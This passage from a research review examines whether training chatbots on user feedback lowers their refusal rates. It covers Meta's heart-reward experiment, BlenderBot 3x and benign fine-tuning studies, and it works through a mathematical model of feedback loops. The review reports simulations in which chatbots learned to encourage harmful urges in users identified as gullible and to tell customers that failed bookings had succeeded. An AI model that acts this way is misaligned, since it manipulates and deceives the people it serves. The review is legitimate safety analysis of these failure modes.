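None of these studies separates the feedback of permissiveness-seeking users from that of other users. WildReward's 572 corrected complaints could have come from hundreds of people who each complained once, or from a few who complained repeatedly. The latter is plausible because a few heavy users produced most of the fiction in WildChat, but Peng and colleagues don't report how many users the complaints came from.

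They did test the effect of the number of users by training reward models on pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. The datasets with more users produced more accurate models. They report this result for RM-Bench's same-style pairs overall, without separate results for refusals, so it doesn't show whether a wider mix of users made the model fairer to refusals. Even if it did, a dataset with more users could still contain a high proportion of people who want a permissive chatbot.

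WildChat's hashed IP addresses would allow a more direct test. Researchers could identify addresses that repeatedly sent explicit requests or jailbreaks, then train two reward models without WildReward's corrections, one excluding feedback from those addresses and the other excluding an equal amount of feedback from other users. If the first model were much better at scoring refusals of harmful requests, the excluded addresses would account for a good part of the bias. If both did about as badly as the uncorrected WildReward, complaints from ordinary users would be enough to produce the bias.

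## Do models trained on user feedback refuse less?

Models trained on user feedback may refuse slightly less, but few studies have measured this. Meta seems to be the only company that has published refusal figures for a chatbot trained on its users' reactions. That chatbot refused slightly fewer harmless requests and broke safety rules slightly more often, but chance could explain both changes. Refusals fell much further in experiments that trained chatbots on ordinary questions and answers, without user feedback. Nobody seems to have retrained a chatbot on feedback from permissiveness-seeking users and then counted its refusals.

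### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant to earn more heart reactions. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the assistant. When the share of replies that new users hearted on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher.

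Han and colleagues first trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They used a million replies from real conversations, deliberately oversampling hearted replies to make up 10 percent of the data. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real heart rate. They suggest using the score, alongside safety and other checks, to decide which models to release. Since the reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals, choosing models this way could favor ones that refuse less, even if they were never trained on hearts.

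The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training for all three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. For each training prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Training applied the heart reward to replies to prompts from real users, and the safety reward to replies to a separate set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

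Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The rows below come from this live test, except the last two, which come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
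| False refusals (%) | 14.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Safety violations (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent in the moderate version and 28 percent in the aggressive one. The smaller increase is only just statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 19 percent.

Han and colleagues think training on hearts mainly changed the assistant's tone, which became more cheerful. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the aggressive version also began saying goodbye to people who had not finished, sometimes in every reply.

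Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer tone or a greater willingness to write romantic or explicit scenes could explain this. Han and colleagues don't report refusals by topic, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

### Fewer false refusals, more violations

The false refusal rate, presumably the share of harmless test prompts that the model refused, fell by 1.1 points in the moderate version and 0.3 points in the aggressive one. The safety violation rate rose by 1.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. A model that had become more willing to answer everything would show both changes, so the figures are consistent with feedback pressure against refusals.

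But if hearts were the cause, tripling their weight should have strengthened the effect. Instead, violations stayed about the same, and most of the fall in false refusals disappeared. Han and colleagues also don't say how many prompts they tested, so it's unclear whether the 1.4-point difference in violations was due to chance. Chance alone would produce a difference that size about a third of the time with 1,000 prompts, but very rarely with 10,000. They also report only one training run per version, so differences between runs could account for some of the changes.

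The violation rate also doesn't measure how often the model justifiably refused. A model can avoid a violation by refusing, changing the subject or giving a harmless answer to a dangerous question. If this model had replaced some refusals with careful partial answers, it would have refused less without any rise in violations.

Han and colleagues knew the reward model was biased against refusals. They tried to remove the biased examples from its training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They then left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to protect justified refusals. This seems to have mostly worked, since the violation rate changed little, but they found that both safety and helpfulness suffered in the two versions trained on hearts.

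The training method probably limited the damage too. The heart reward could favor an answer over a refusal only if at least one of the four replies was an answer. If the model refuses a certain request 90 percent of the time, the chance of this is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

For a request that the model refuses 99 percent of the time, the chance is about 4 percent. Firm refusals, such as refusals to give bomb instructions, would therefore have been hard to train away. It would have been easier to train away refusals to write mildly erotic scenes, which the model sometimes writes anyway. A single violation rate across all the test prompts could hide that difference.

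Some of the increase in violations may have come from giving safety less weight rather than from what users liked. Adding a third reward reduced safety's share of the total weight from 30 percent to 27 percent in the moderate version and 23 percent in the aggressive one. Any other reward with the same weight would have reduced it just as much. To separate the two explanations, Meta would have needed another version with an extra reward unrelated to users' opinions.

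OpenAI described a similar problem with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. It concluded that the thumbs data and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery. OpenAI didn't say how much the thumbs data contributed, or whether the main signal also supported refusals. If it did, adding thumbs data could have weakened refusals even if no user had ever given a refusal a thumbs-down.

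### BlenderBot and its hostile users

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many users tried to provoke it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the conversations and users' reactions to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. By that definition, 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations (26 percent) were adversarial.

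These conversations contained 29 percent of the chatbot's messages but only about 19 percent of the thumbs-up and 21 percent of the thumbs-down. A group can therefore account for a large share of a chatbot's messages but a smaller share of the ratings. Adversarial users aren't the same as permissiveness-seeking users, though. Some were just insulting or testing the chatbot, and someone enjoying an erotic scene might rate replies more often.

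Xu and colleagues tried several training methods on a small version of the chatbot. In one, a reward model labeled all of BlenderBot's logged replies as good or bad, and training encouraged the good ones and discouraged the bad. The reward model had learned from paid workers' ratings and safety datasets as well as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After training, the share of replies that the reward model rated as good rose from 83.3 to 90.4 percent, but the share that a safety classifier judged safe did not rise.

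In ordinary conversations, 98.2 percent of replies were safe before training and 97.8 percent after. The share hardly changed in moderately adversarial conversations, but fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent in the most adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labeled as good were unsafe. The second explanation resembles the concern about permissiveness-seeking users, but these figures can't confirm it, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of the reward model's sources. The figures also measure unsafe replies rather than refusals, so an insult counts as much as a dangerous answer.

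The researchers then reversed the decline by teaching the chatbot when to refuse. They found unsafe replies in the log and replaced each with a polite suggestion to change the subject. After training on these examples, the small model gave safe replies more than 99 percent of the time, even in the most adversarial conversations.

The first version of this fix caused severe over-refusal. The researchers had used the same replacement sentence every time, and the chatbot began to use it in harmless conversations too. The share of replies that the reward model rated as good fell to 39.7 percent. When the researchers varied the sentence and penalized its use in harmless conversations, the share rose back to 90.4 percent and safety stayed above 99 percent.

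For the full-sized model, Xu and colleagues also discarded thumbs-up ratings from users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, the share of replies that paid workers judged inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent in ordinary conversations. This suggests that training on data from hostile users doesn't have to make a chatbot less safe if the developer controls which data it learns from. But the company did not report the same comparison for the full-sized model in adversarial conversations, where the small model had done worst.

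### Simulated users who reward encouragement

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger changes, but with simulated users. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot that already had safety training. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

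None of the simulated users asked for sexual role-play. The closest were users who told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as violence, theft or drug use, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot almost always gave sensible advice before training, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging most of these users. One, a pharmacist, wanted to sell her pharmacy's medication to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this a clever plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

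In another set of conversations, users asked about politics and rewarded agreement. The chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme views. This is closer to flattery than to refusing less, although some developers would want a model to refuse to endorse such views.

In Williams and colleagues' first experiments, every user rewarded bad behavior. They then repeated the experiment about harmful urges with a population in which only some users rewarded it and the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot could see notes describing the first group as gullible or dependent on it. Even when that group made up 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

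The chatbot learned to distinguish between users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, the chatbot had no notes and both groups began with identical messages, so it had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded encouragement and in 20 percent of those with users who didn't. When a chatbot can't easily tell its users apart, a group that rewards harmful replies can make its behavior worse for everyone.

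If permissiveness-seeking users had the same effect, a chatbot might stop refusing them and go on refusing everyone else. An ordinary safety test would barely register the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses 95 percent of harmful requests, and that training lowers this to 10 percent for 2 percent of its users. The overall refusal rate would still be

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 93%

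Williams and colleagues similarly found that when 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot scored no differently than before on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

They also tried adding standard safety data to the training, but it had little effect on the encouragement of harmful urges, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Meta's safety reward appears to have worked much better, perhaps because it had less to counteract. A heart reaction is a weak and rare signal that mostly rewards warmth, whereas the simulated users directly rewarded the harm.

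The main reason for caution is that Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward harmful replies. They then showed that a chatbot can learn to supply such replies. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, but argue that it is plausible for a small minority. The same behavior appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are old and fairly small.

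There seems to be no replication with real users, or with refusals as the outcome. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes the nearest later experiment, which retrained small models every night on the tasks that a simulated user's reaction suggested had gone well. In one test, customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their task, and 80 percent of the attempts it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. This fits with another finding by Williams and colleagues, that their chatbot learned to tell customers a failed booking had succeeded. Neither result carries over easily to refusals, because users can see when they have been refused.

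Simulations can also leave out users who reward bad replies. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* trained chatbots on simulated reactions, then tested them on three safety benchmarks. Its simulated users gave positive feedback only to replies that the dataset labeled as good.

### Copying the logs

Supervised fine-tuning on user logs can also change how often a model refuses, even without ratings. If a log contains nine refusals and one answer to the same request, a model trained on it should learn to refuse that request about nine times in ten. Imitation alone therefore reproduces the refusal rate of the chatbot that produced the log, whether that chatbot was strict or lenient.

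Ratings can shift this mix if the developer removes disliked replies first. Let r be the share of borderline requests that the logged chatbot refused, and let k and a be the shares of refusals and answers that survive the removal. The new share of refusals is

rk / (rk + (1 − r)a)

Suppose the chatbot refused half of these requests, and users marked down 60 percent of the refusals and 20 percent of the answers. Then k, the share of refusals kept, is 0.4, and a, the share of answers kept, is 0.8, so only a third of the remaining examples are refusals. The users' dislike of refusals therefore affects the new chatbot's training data, even though the developer has trained no reward model.

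Zhao and colleagues trained their own chatbot, WildLlama, on raw WildChat conversations from April 9 to July 16, 2023, without filtering them by ratings. All but the last three weeks of that data came from before OpenAI's June 27 update, when the logged chatbots were still producing a lot of explicit text. WildLlama probably learned some of that leniency, but Zhao and colleagues tested only the quality of its answers, not how often it refused. It scored 6.35 out of 10 for quality, slightly above the 6.26 for Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chatbot of the same size.

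Xu and colleagues also found that adding all of BlenderBot's logged replies, good or bad, to the training data raised the share of good replies by only about one percentage point, while adding the users' messages lowered it by about four. They didn't report the effect on safety.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later used WildChat to train a newer model but left the same gap. The researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 write new replies. When a user's next message asked for a change, the model revised its reply, and training favored the revision over the original. To keep out harmful requests and other poor data, the researchers dropped revisions that a reward model scored below the original. A user's complaint about a refusal could therefore weaken refusals only if the model's revision answered the request and the reward model scored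 that answer at least as high as the refusal.

This filtering raised the gain on one measure of user satisfaction from 2.5 to 23.4 points. Jin and colleagues also report improvements in personalization and mathematics, but they don't report refusal rates.

Their method also gave the model a summary of each user's past preferences, including whether the user often role-played with recurring characters. This could plausibly have taught the model to refuse some users less than others, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, and an average over all users might not show the difference.

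### Losing refusals without anyone objecting

The best recent measurements of refusals after fine-tuning use datasets with hardly any borderline requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven chat models after fine-tuning them on several such datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of general instructions and good answers. Zhao and colleagues had found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.01 percent of user messages in Alpaca and none in Dolly, far fewer than in WildChat.

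The researchers trained each model three times on each dataset with LoRA, which takes little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, and training on Dolly did so in 18. Compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. A dataset of programming instructions weakened refusals in 15 of 21 cases, typically by 15 points. Training the whole model instead of an add-on weakened refusals more, and those models complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests.

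The models had trained on thousands of examples of doing what the user asked, none of which included a user complaining about a refusal or praising a harmful answer. As the paper's title indicates, the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, so they seem to have lost the tendency to refuse but not the ability to recognize when they should.

Training on narrower datasets, such as collections of math problems, changed refusal rates by only a few points, with one exception. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two other models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The two papers may disagree because they used different models. Chance may also have contributed, since in the first paper, repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by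 as much as 26.

WildChat is more like Alpaca and Dolly than like a set of math problems, because it consists mostly of requests that were fulfilled. Refusals are rare in it, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found that they made up only about 2.5 percent of replies in the LMSYS log. Fine-tuning a strict chatbot on either log would probably weaken its refusals, perhaps by more than Alpaca did, since the logs also contain explicit answers. The refusals in the logs might offset some of this effect.

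Deleting from the log every conversation that a moderation tool flags might not help, because this removes refusals of explicit requests along with the explicit scenes. The remaining conversations are mostly ordinary and compliant, much like those in the Alpaca dataset.

These experiments exaggerate the risk for a finished product in one respect. The researchers tested the models right after fine-tuning them, whereas a company would normally add more safety training before release. BlenderBot's recovery suggests that such training can work. If refusals decline after a company trains a model on its logs, its users didn't necessarily cause the decline.

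### Which studies measured refusals, and whose feedback they used

The studies that measure refusals most directly have the least to do with user feedback. From the most direct measure to the least, they are:

| Study | What the model learned from | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* | Ordinary instructions and answers | Compliance with harmful requests |
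| Han and colleagues | Real users' hearts, plus annotators' judgments | False refusals and safety violations |
| Xu and colleagues | Real users' thumbs, plus paid workers' ratings | Unsafe replies |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Encouragement of harmful acts |
| Jin and colleagues | Real users' follow-up messages | Quality and personalization |
| OpenAI | Real users' thumbs, among other signals | Nothing published on refusals |

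Only Han and colleagues both used real users' feedback and published a refusal rate, and that rate covers over-refusals. Peng and colleagues found a strong bias in WildReward before they corrected its labels, but they never measured refusals in a chatbot trained on the uncorrected version.

None of the real users in these studies had chosen a chatbot because it was permissive. Meta's assistant serves the general public. BlenderBot had many hostile users, but Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to news coverage and social media. Far fewer conversations were adversarial in a small trial before the launch, whose users came through advertisements. The publicity changed who used BlenderBot, and therefore what data Meta collected, but the chatbot's leniency may have had little to do with that change.

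Only Williams and colleagues deliberately varied the share of users who rewarded harmful replies. Since 2 percent was enough, a chatbot that can recognize such users may need only a few of them to learn to treat them differently. Self-selection would then matter less than in the earlier example of rated refusals, where everyone's ratings shape a single refusal rate for all users.

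## Does the effect grow when a model is retrained again and again?

The effect can grow if permissiveness-seeking users dislike refusals more than other people do and use a chatbot more as it refuses less. Its size depends on how heavily the developer weighs user feedback. In the worked example below, self-selection lowers the refusal rate by about one percentage point when feedback has little weight and by 35 points when that weight is four times as large. Several theorems describe loops of this kind, but nobody seems to have counted refusals over several rounds of retraining while the user base changed in response.

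### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and no study has estimated them. Let r be the share of borderline requests that a chatbot refuses, and p the share of feedback on those requests that comes from permissiveness-seeking users. As the chatbot refuses less, it attracts more of them:

p = 0.1 + 0.5(1 − r)

If the chatbot refuses every borderline request, these users supply 10 percent of the feedback. If it refuses none, they supply 60 percent.

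The pressure against refusing, g, averages the two groups' dislike of refusals:

g = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

A group's dislike of refusals is the share of refusals it marks down minus the share of answers it marks down. If permissiveness-seeking users mark down 80 percent of refusals and 20 percent of answers, their dislike is 0.6. If other users mark down 30 percent of refusals and 20 percent of answers, their dislike is 0.1.

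Finally, suppose that the developer's safety objective alone would produce a refusal rate of 90 percent, and that user feedback lowers this in proportion to the pressure:

new r = 0.9 − k·g

Here k is the weight of user feedback relative to the safety objective, and r cannot fall below 0. The process has settled once retraining no longer changes r.

With k = 2, a chatbot that starts with a refusal rate r of 0.90 has a p of 0.15. The first retraining lowers r to 0.55. The more lenient chatbot attracts new users, which raises p to about 0.33, and the second retraining lowers r to about 0.38. Later rounds lower r to 0.29, 0.24 and eventually 0.20, when permissiveness-seeking users supply half of the feedback. If p had stayed at 0.15, r would have stopped at 0.55 after the first round.

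| Weight of feedback (k) | Final r if p stays at 0.15 | Final r if p changes | Final p if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

Self-selection has little effect when k = 0.5. When k = 4, refusals disappear in the second round, although a fifth of them would have remained with a fixed population.

### The multiplier

Suppose refusals fall by 10 points. This raises p by 5 points, because p changes half as much as r. Each point of p raises the pressure by half a point, since the two groups' dislike differs by 0.5. The pressure therefore rises by 2.5 points, and the next retraining lowers r by another 2.5k points, which is 0.25k times the original fall. That fall attracts more users and causes another, again 0.25k times as large. Adding them all up gives

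1 + 0.25k + (0.25k)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.25k)

The total fall in refusals is the fall with a fixed population, 0.175k, multiplied by this number. The multiplier is 1.14 for k = 0.5 and 2 for k = 2. At k = 4 each fall is as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit and refusals fall until they reach zero.

Refusals disappear well before that point, at k = 2.25, when the total fall reaches 0.9 and the multiplier is still only about 2.3. If p were fixed at 0.15, some refusals would remain until k reached about 5.1.

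The 0.25 is the product of the difference in dislike between the groups (0.5) and the responsiveness of p to r (also 0.5), both of which a developer could try to measure. If either is zero, the multiplier is 1. If everyone had a dislike of 0.6, for example, the pressure would be 0.6 whoever used the chatbot, and with k = 0.5 the refusal rate would drop to 0.60 in one round and stay there. This is a much bigger loss than the fall to 0.80 in the table, and self-selection contributes nothing to it.

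Real users may be closer to this case than to the original example. Chatbot Arena voters as a whole gave ethical refusals only 14 percent of their decided votes, so a dislike of 0.1 for other users is probably too low.

### When retraining settles

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles in such cases. Their theorem requires a loss function (the measure of error that training minimizes) that is smooth and curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if

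ε < γ / β

where ε is how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. Roughly, the data must react less than the loss function pulls the model back. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions fails.

One of their examples is a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. Retraining turns a forecast θ into μ + εθ, which settles at μ/(1 − ε). The chatbot example has the same form. If x is the fall in refusals from 0.9, each round gives

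new x = 0.175k + 0.25k·x

so 0.175k takes the place of μ and 0.25k the place of ε.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved the theorem closest to the chatbot example. Each retraining replaces the current predictions f with

new f = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

Hardt calls αf* the stable signal, meaning the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Here β measures the model's influence on its own data, unlike the β above, and δ is an optional penalty on large predictions. Without the penalty, the stable point is αf*/(1 − β), and retraining reaches it from other starting points only if β is between −1 and 1. In the chatbot example β is 0.25k, so k must be below 4 for retraining to reach the stable point.

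Hardt's main result is that a large enough penalty makes retraining settle no matter how strong the model's influence is. If the developer in the example penalized departures from the 90 percent refusal rate with δ = 1, the k = 4 case would settle at 0.20 instead of 0. But the chatbot would still refuse less than the policy requires, because the stable signal in the example is the original users' dislike of refusals. A refusal rate is an absolute value, and Hardt notes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives rather than their absolute values.

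A less prominent result in the same paper is that self-selection matters only if it changes how people react to the same request. If some requests become more common but people react to each one as before, the best prediction for each request doesn't change. An influx of erotic requests therefore wouldn't, by itself, make refusals of them score worse. Refusing to tell a tasteless joke would score worse if the people who now ask for it minded a refusal more than those who used to ask for it.

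This result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to treat every request separately. Actual reward models generalize from one refusal to another, which is presumably why 572 corrected labels changed WildReward so much. Many complaints about refused sex scenes could therefore lower the scores of other refusals.

It also matters whether the chatbot can tell its users apart, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do. The type of user is then part of the input, so adding users of one type doesn't change the best reply to either type. The overall refusal rate would still fall as more permissiveness-seeking users arrived.

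*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which examines repeated training on human feedback, gives another reason not to rely on the convergence theorems. It concludes that the limit Perdomo's theorem places on how strongly the data react generally doesn't hold in this setting, because a small change in a reward model can change the resulting chatbot a great deal. Retraining might still settle, but the theorem can't guarantee it, and refusals could drop suddenly instead of in the smooth steps of the worked example.

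### Users who leave, and chatbots that compete for them

The chatbot example simply assumes that lenient behavior changes the mix of users. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled people's decisions to stay or leave:

next number of users = current number × share who stay + new arrivals

In this setup, the share of each group's users who stay falls as the system serves that group worse. The developer then retrains the system to minimize the average error over its current users. In one simulation, two groups started at the same size and received similarly accurate service. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, so retraining favored the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group supplied almost no data.

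Hashimoto and colleagues also derived a condition under which a balanced mix of users becomes unstable. In their simplest case, one group wants the system to output −1 and the other wants 1. The loss is the squared distance between the output and what a user wants, and a share e^(−loss) of users stays each round. An output of 0 treats both groups equally. But the measure of how much the groups' interests conflict is 4, which is above the threshold of about 3.4 set by how readily users leave. Any small imbalance therefore grows until the system serves only one group.

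If −1 stands for refusing and 1 for answering, this suggests that small early differences in who uses two similar chatbots could make one strict and the other lenient. The worked example can't produce this, since below k = 4 it always settles at the same point. However, the analogy only holds if some people leave when a chatbot answers borderline requests. Some may leave because it gets a bad reputation or makes their conversations sexual uninvited, but most people who never make such requests would hardly notice. The pull towards strictness is therefore probably weaker than the pull towards leniency.

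Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, extended this kind of analysis to several competing services. Users gradually move to whichever service works better for them, and each service retrains on the users it has. One of the paper's examples is a pair of language models, one better at creative tasks and the other at homework, that each attract more and more of the prompts they already handle well.

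They proved that, in a stable outcome, each group normally uses just one service. A group can stay divided only if the services it uses are equally good for it and none could serve it better, and an arbitrarily small change can upset this balance. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) is about the political version of this sorting.

Complete sorting would have opposite effects on two chatbots. Suppose both follow the equations above with k = 2, and one ends up with all the permissiveness-seeking users. Its pressure is 0.6, and its refusals fall to zero. The other chatbot's pressure falls to 0.1, and it refuses 70 percent of borderline requests, up from the 55 percent it would refuse with p at 0.15. The developer of a strict chatbot may therefore gain from its competitors' leniency, while more borderline requests get answered overall.

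Dean and colleagues also proved that the users' total loss never rises under these dynamics, and they treat a lower total as higher social welfare. This measure would be misleading for refusals because it reflects only how well the services suit their users, so measured welfare would rise if a bomb-maker found a chatbot willing to help. The services in their theory also optimize only for their current users, whereas a chatbot developer normally has a safety objective too.

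### How realistic are the assumptions?

Nobody has published an estimate of k. The weights in Meta's experiment with heart reactions can't substitute for one, because k also depends on how strongly the chatbot responds to a given reward.

The responsiveness of p is also uncertain, and 0.5 may be too high. Many users keep trying after a refusal, and Character.AI's users often complain about its restrictions without leaving. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites studies in which people reworded their prompts to get better results and used a language model less after seeing it make errors. Rewording keeps p stable, while using the chatbot less makes p respond to refusals. The second pattern resembles the "selection effect" in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), where some users leave after a flat refusal and those who stay continue to shape the system with their feedback.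 That account is conceptual and doesn't measure how many users leave.

If p started at 0.15 but responded to r with a strength of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the k = 2 case would settle at 0.46 instead of 0.20, so the effect grows less when users are persistent. Persistent users may still be a problem for the developer because they keep rating refusals, which makes the initial pressure larger. If they supplied 30 percent of the feedback even to a strict chatbot, and never more than that, r would drop to 0.40 in the first round.

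The number of people who want borderline content is also limited. If p could never exceed 0.2, r would settle at 0.50 for k = 2 and at 0.10 for k = 4, so some refusals would remain even in the extreme case. But a small group can produce a lot of data, as WildChat's heavy users did, and so could raise p considerably.

Feedback can also change because the same people change their minds. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) distinguishes between attracting users who are easier to please and altering the preferences of existing ones. In the paper's simulation, a recommender system learned to polarize users early so that its later political recommendations would succeed more often. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop between language models and their users' opinions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human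 Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes drift towards what the retrained model produces.

If ordinary users got used to a lenient chatbot, the effect could matter as much as self-selection. Suppose their dislike of refusals rose from 0.1 to 0.3. With k = 2, p still at 0.15 and no new users, the refusal rate would fall to 0.21, almost the same rate that self-selection produced.

The least realistic assumption is that the developer does nothing. A company that noticed the fall could reduce k, add safety data or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its flattering update to GPT-4o. The damage in the worked example is easy to reverse. If the developer cut k from 2 to 0.5 after r had reached 0.20, r would recover to 0.73 in one round and 0.79 in the next. Hardt proved more generally that the effect of the starting point fades, even if conditions keep changing, as long as the model's influence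 stays safely below the limit in every round. For this to hold for a chatbot, the users attracted by its leniency must also leave as readily as they came.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The longest published record of a chatbot repeatedly retrained with data from real users comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed from January 2024 to April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch. For each new version, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare and rewrite replies, updated the reward models and retrained the chatbot.

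The false refusal rate on users' prompts fell from more than 20 percent to less than 5 percent, with some increases along the way. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, it peaked at over 30 percent in versions 5 and 6 and ended at around 20 percent.

Meta was deliberately trying to produce this decline, which resembles the predicted one. Annotators consistently checked whether replies were false refusals, and the team corrected versions that had become too cautious. Annotators' preferences were the main reward. The team found predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up too easy to exploit as a direct reward, so it used them only to help choose example replies. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the chatbot made justified refusals or how its mix of users changed, so the whole decline could come from correcting false refusals.

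They call the process self-correcting because bad results in one version usually disappeared within a few more versions. Self-correction depends on measuring the right things. Meta's safety tests and attempts to provoke harmful replies might have caught the chatbot refusing fewer dangerous requests, but could have missed a gradual change in how it handled sexual role-play if the tests didn't cover it.

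The team also found that training on prompts from the latest version's users, instead of prompts collected with earlier versions, raised one measure of engagement by 10.6 percent. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep retraining on whoever is using the chatbot now. The team also tried choosing difficult training prompts by their low reward scores, but this over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four, because long conversations tended to score lower, so it switched to another rule. How prompts are sampled can evidently change the training mix as much as a large influx of users would.

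The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A developer's average rating could therefore change because people used the chatbot for different things, even if its replies stayed the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, warned of this problem in recommender systems, which can appear to improve by driving away the users they serve badly. In their simulations, user interests drifted earlier and faster when an outer process repeatedly copied the best-scoring systems. A company that compares user engagement to choose which chatbot to release is running a similar process, and could unintentionally select a version that attracts permissiveness-seeking users.

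### Experiments with refusals or with feedback, but not both

In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, harmful behavior became more extreme from round to round, although the share of users who rewarded it stayed fixed within each experiment. Each round of training may move a chatbot only part of the way towards what its current users reward, so such growth alone is not a sign of self-selection. The worked example leaves out this gradual movement because it assumes that every retraining brings the chatbot fully in line with what its current users reward.

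*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports refusal rates after repeated updates, but those updates did not use user feedback. The researchers let a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks, build up a memory of its past work. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 percent, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The agent learned from its own experience, so a change in users can't explain the result.

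A company could test for the loop with data it already has. Hardt shows that, if nothing else changes, three consecutive models are enough to estimate the strength of the feedback. In the k = 2 example, refusals fall by 35 points in the first round and 17.5 in the second. Dividing the second drop by the first gives 0.5, which equals 0.25k. This estimate can't be made from Meta's record because the team changed its data and methods between versions.

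Even a clean ratio would reflect changes in existing users' tastes and slow training as well as self-selection. To isolate self-selection, the company could retrain two copies of the chatbot in each round, using equal amounts of feedback. One copy would be trained on feedback from all current users, and the other only on feedback from accounts that existed before the first round. If the first copy refused less and the gap widened over several rounds, newcomers would be the likely cause.

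## Have public chatbots come to refuse less, and did user feedback cause it?

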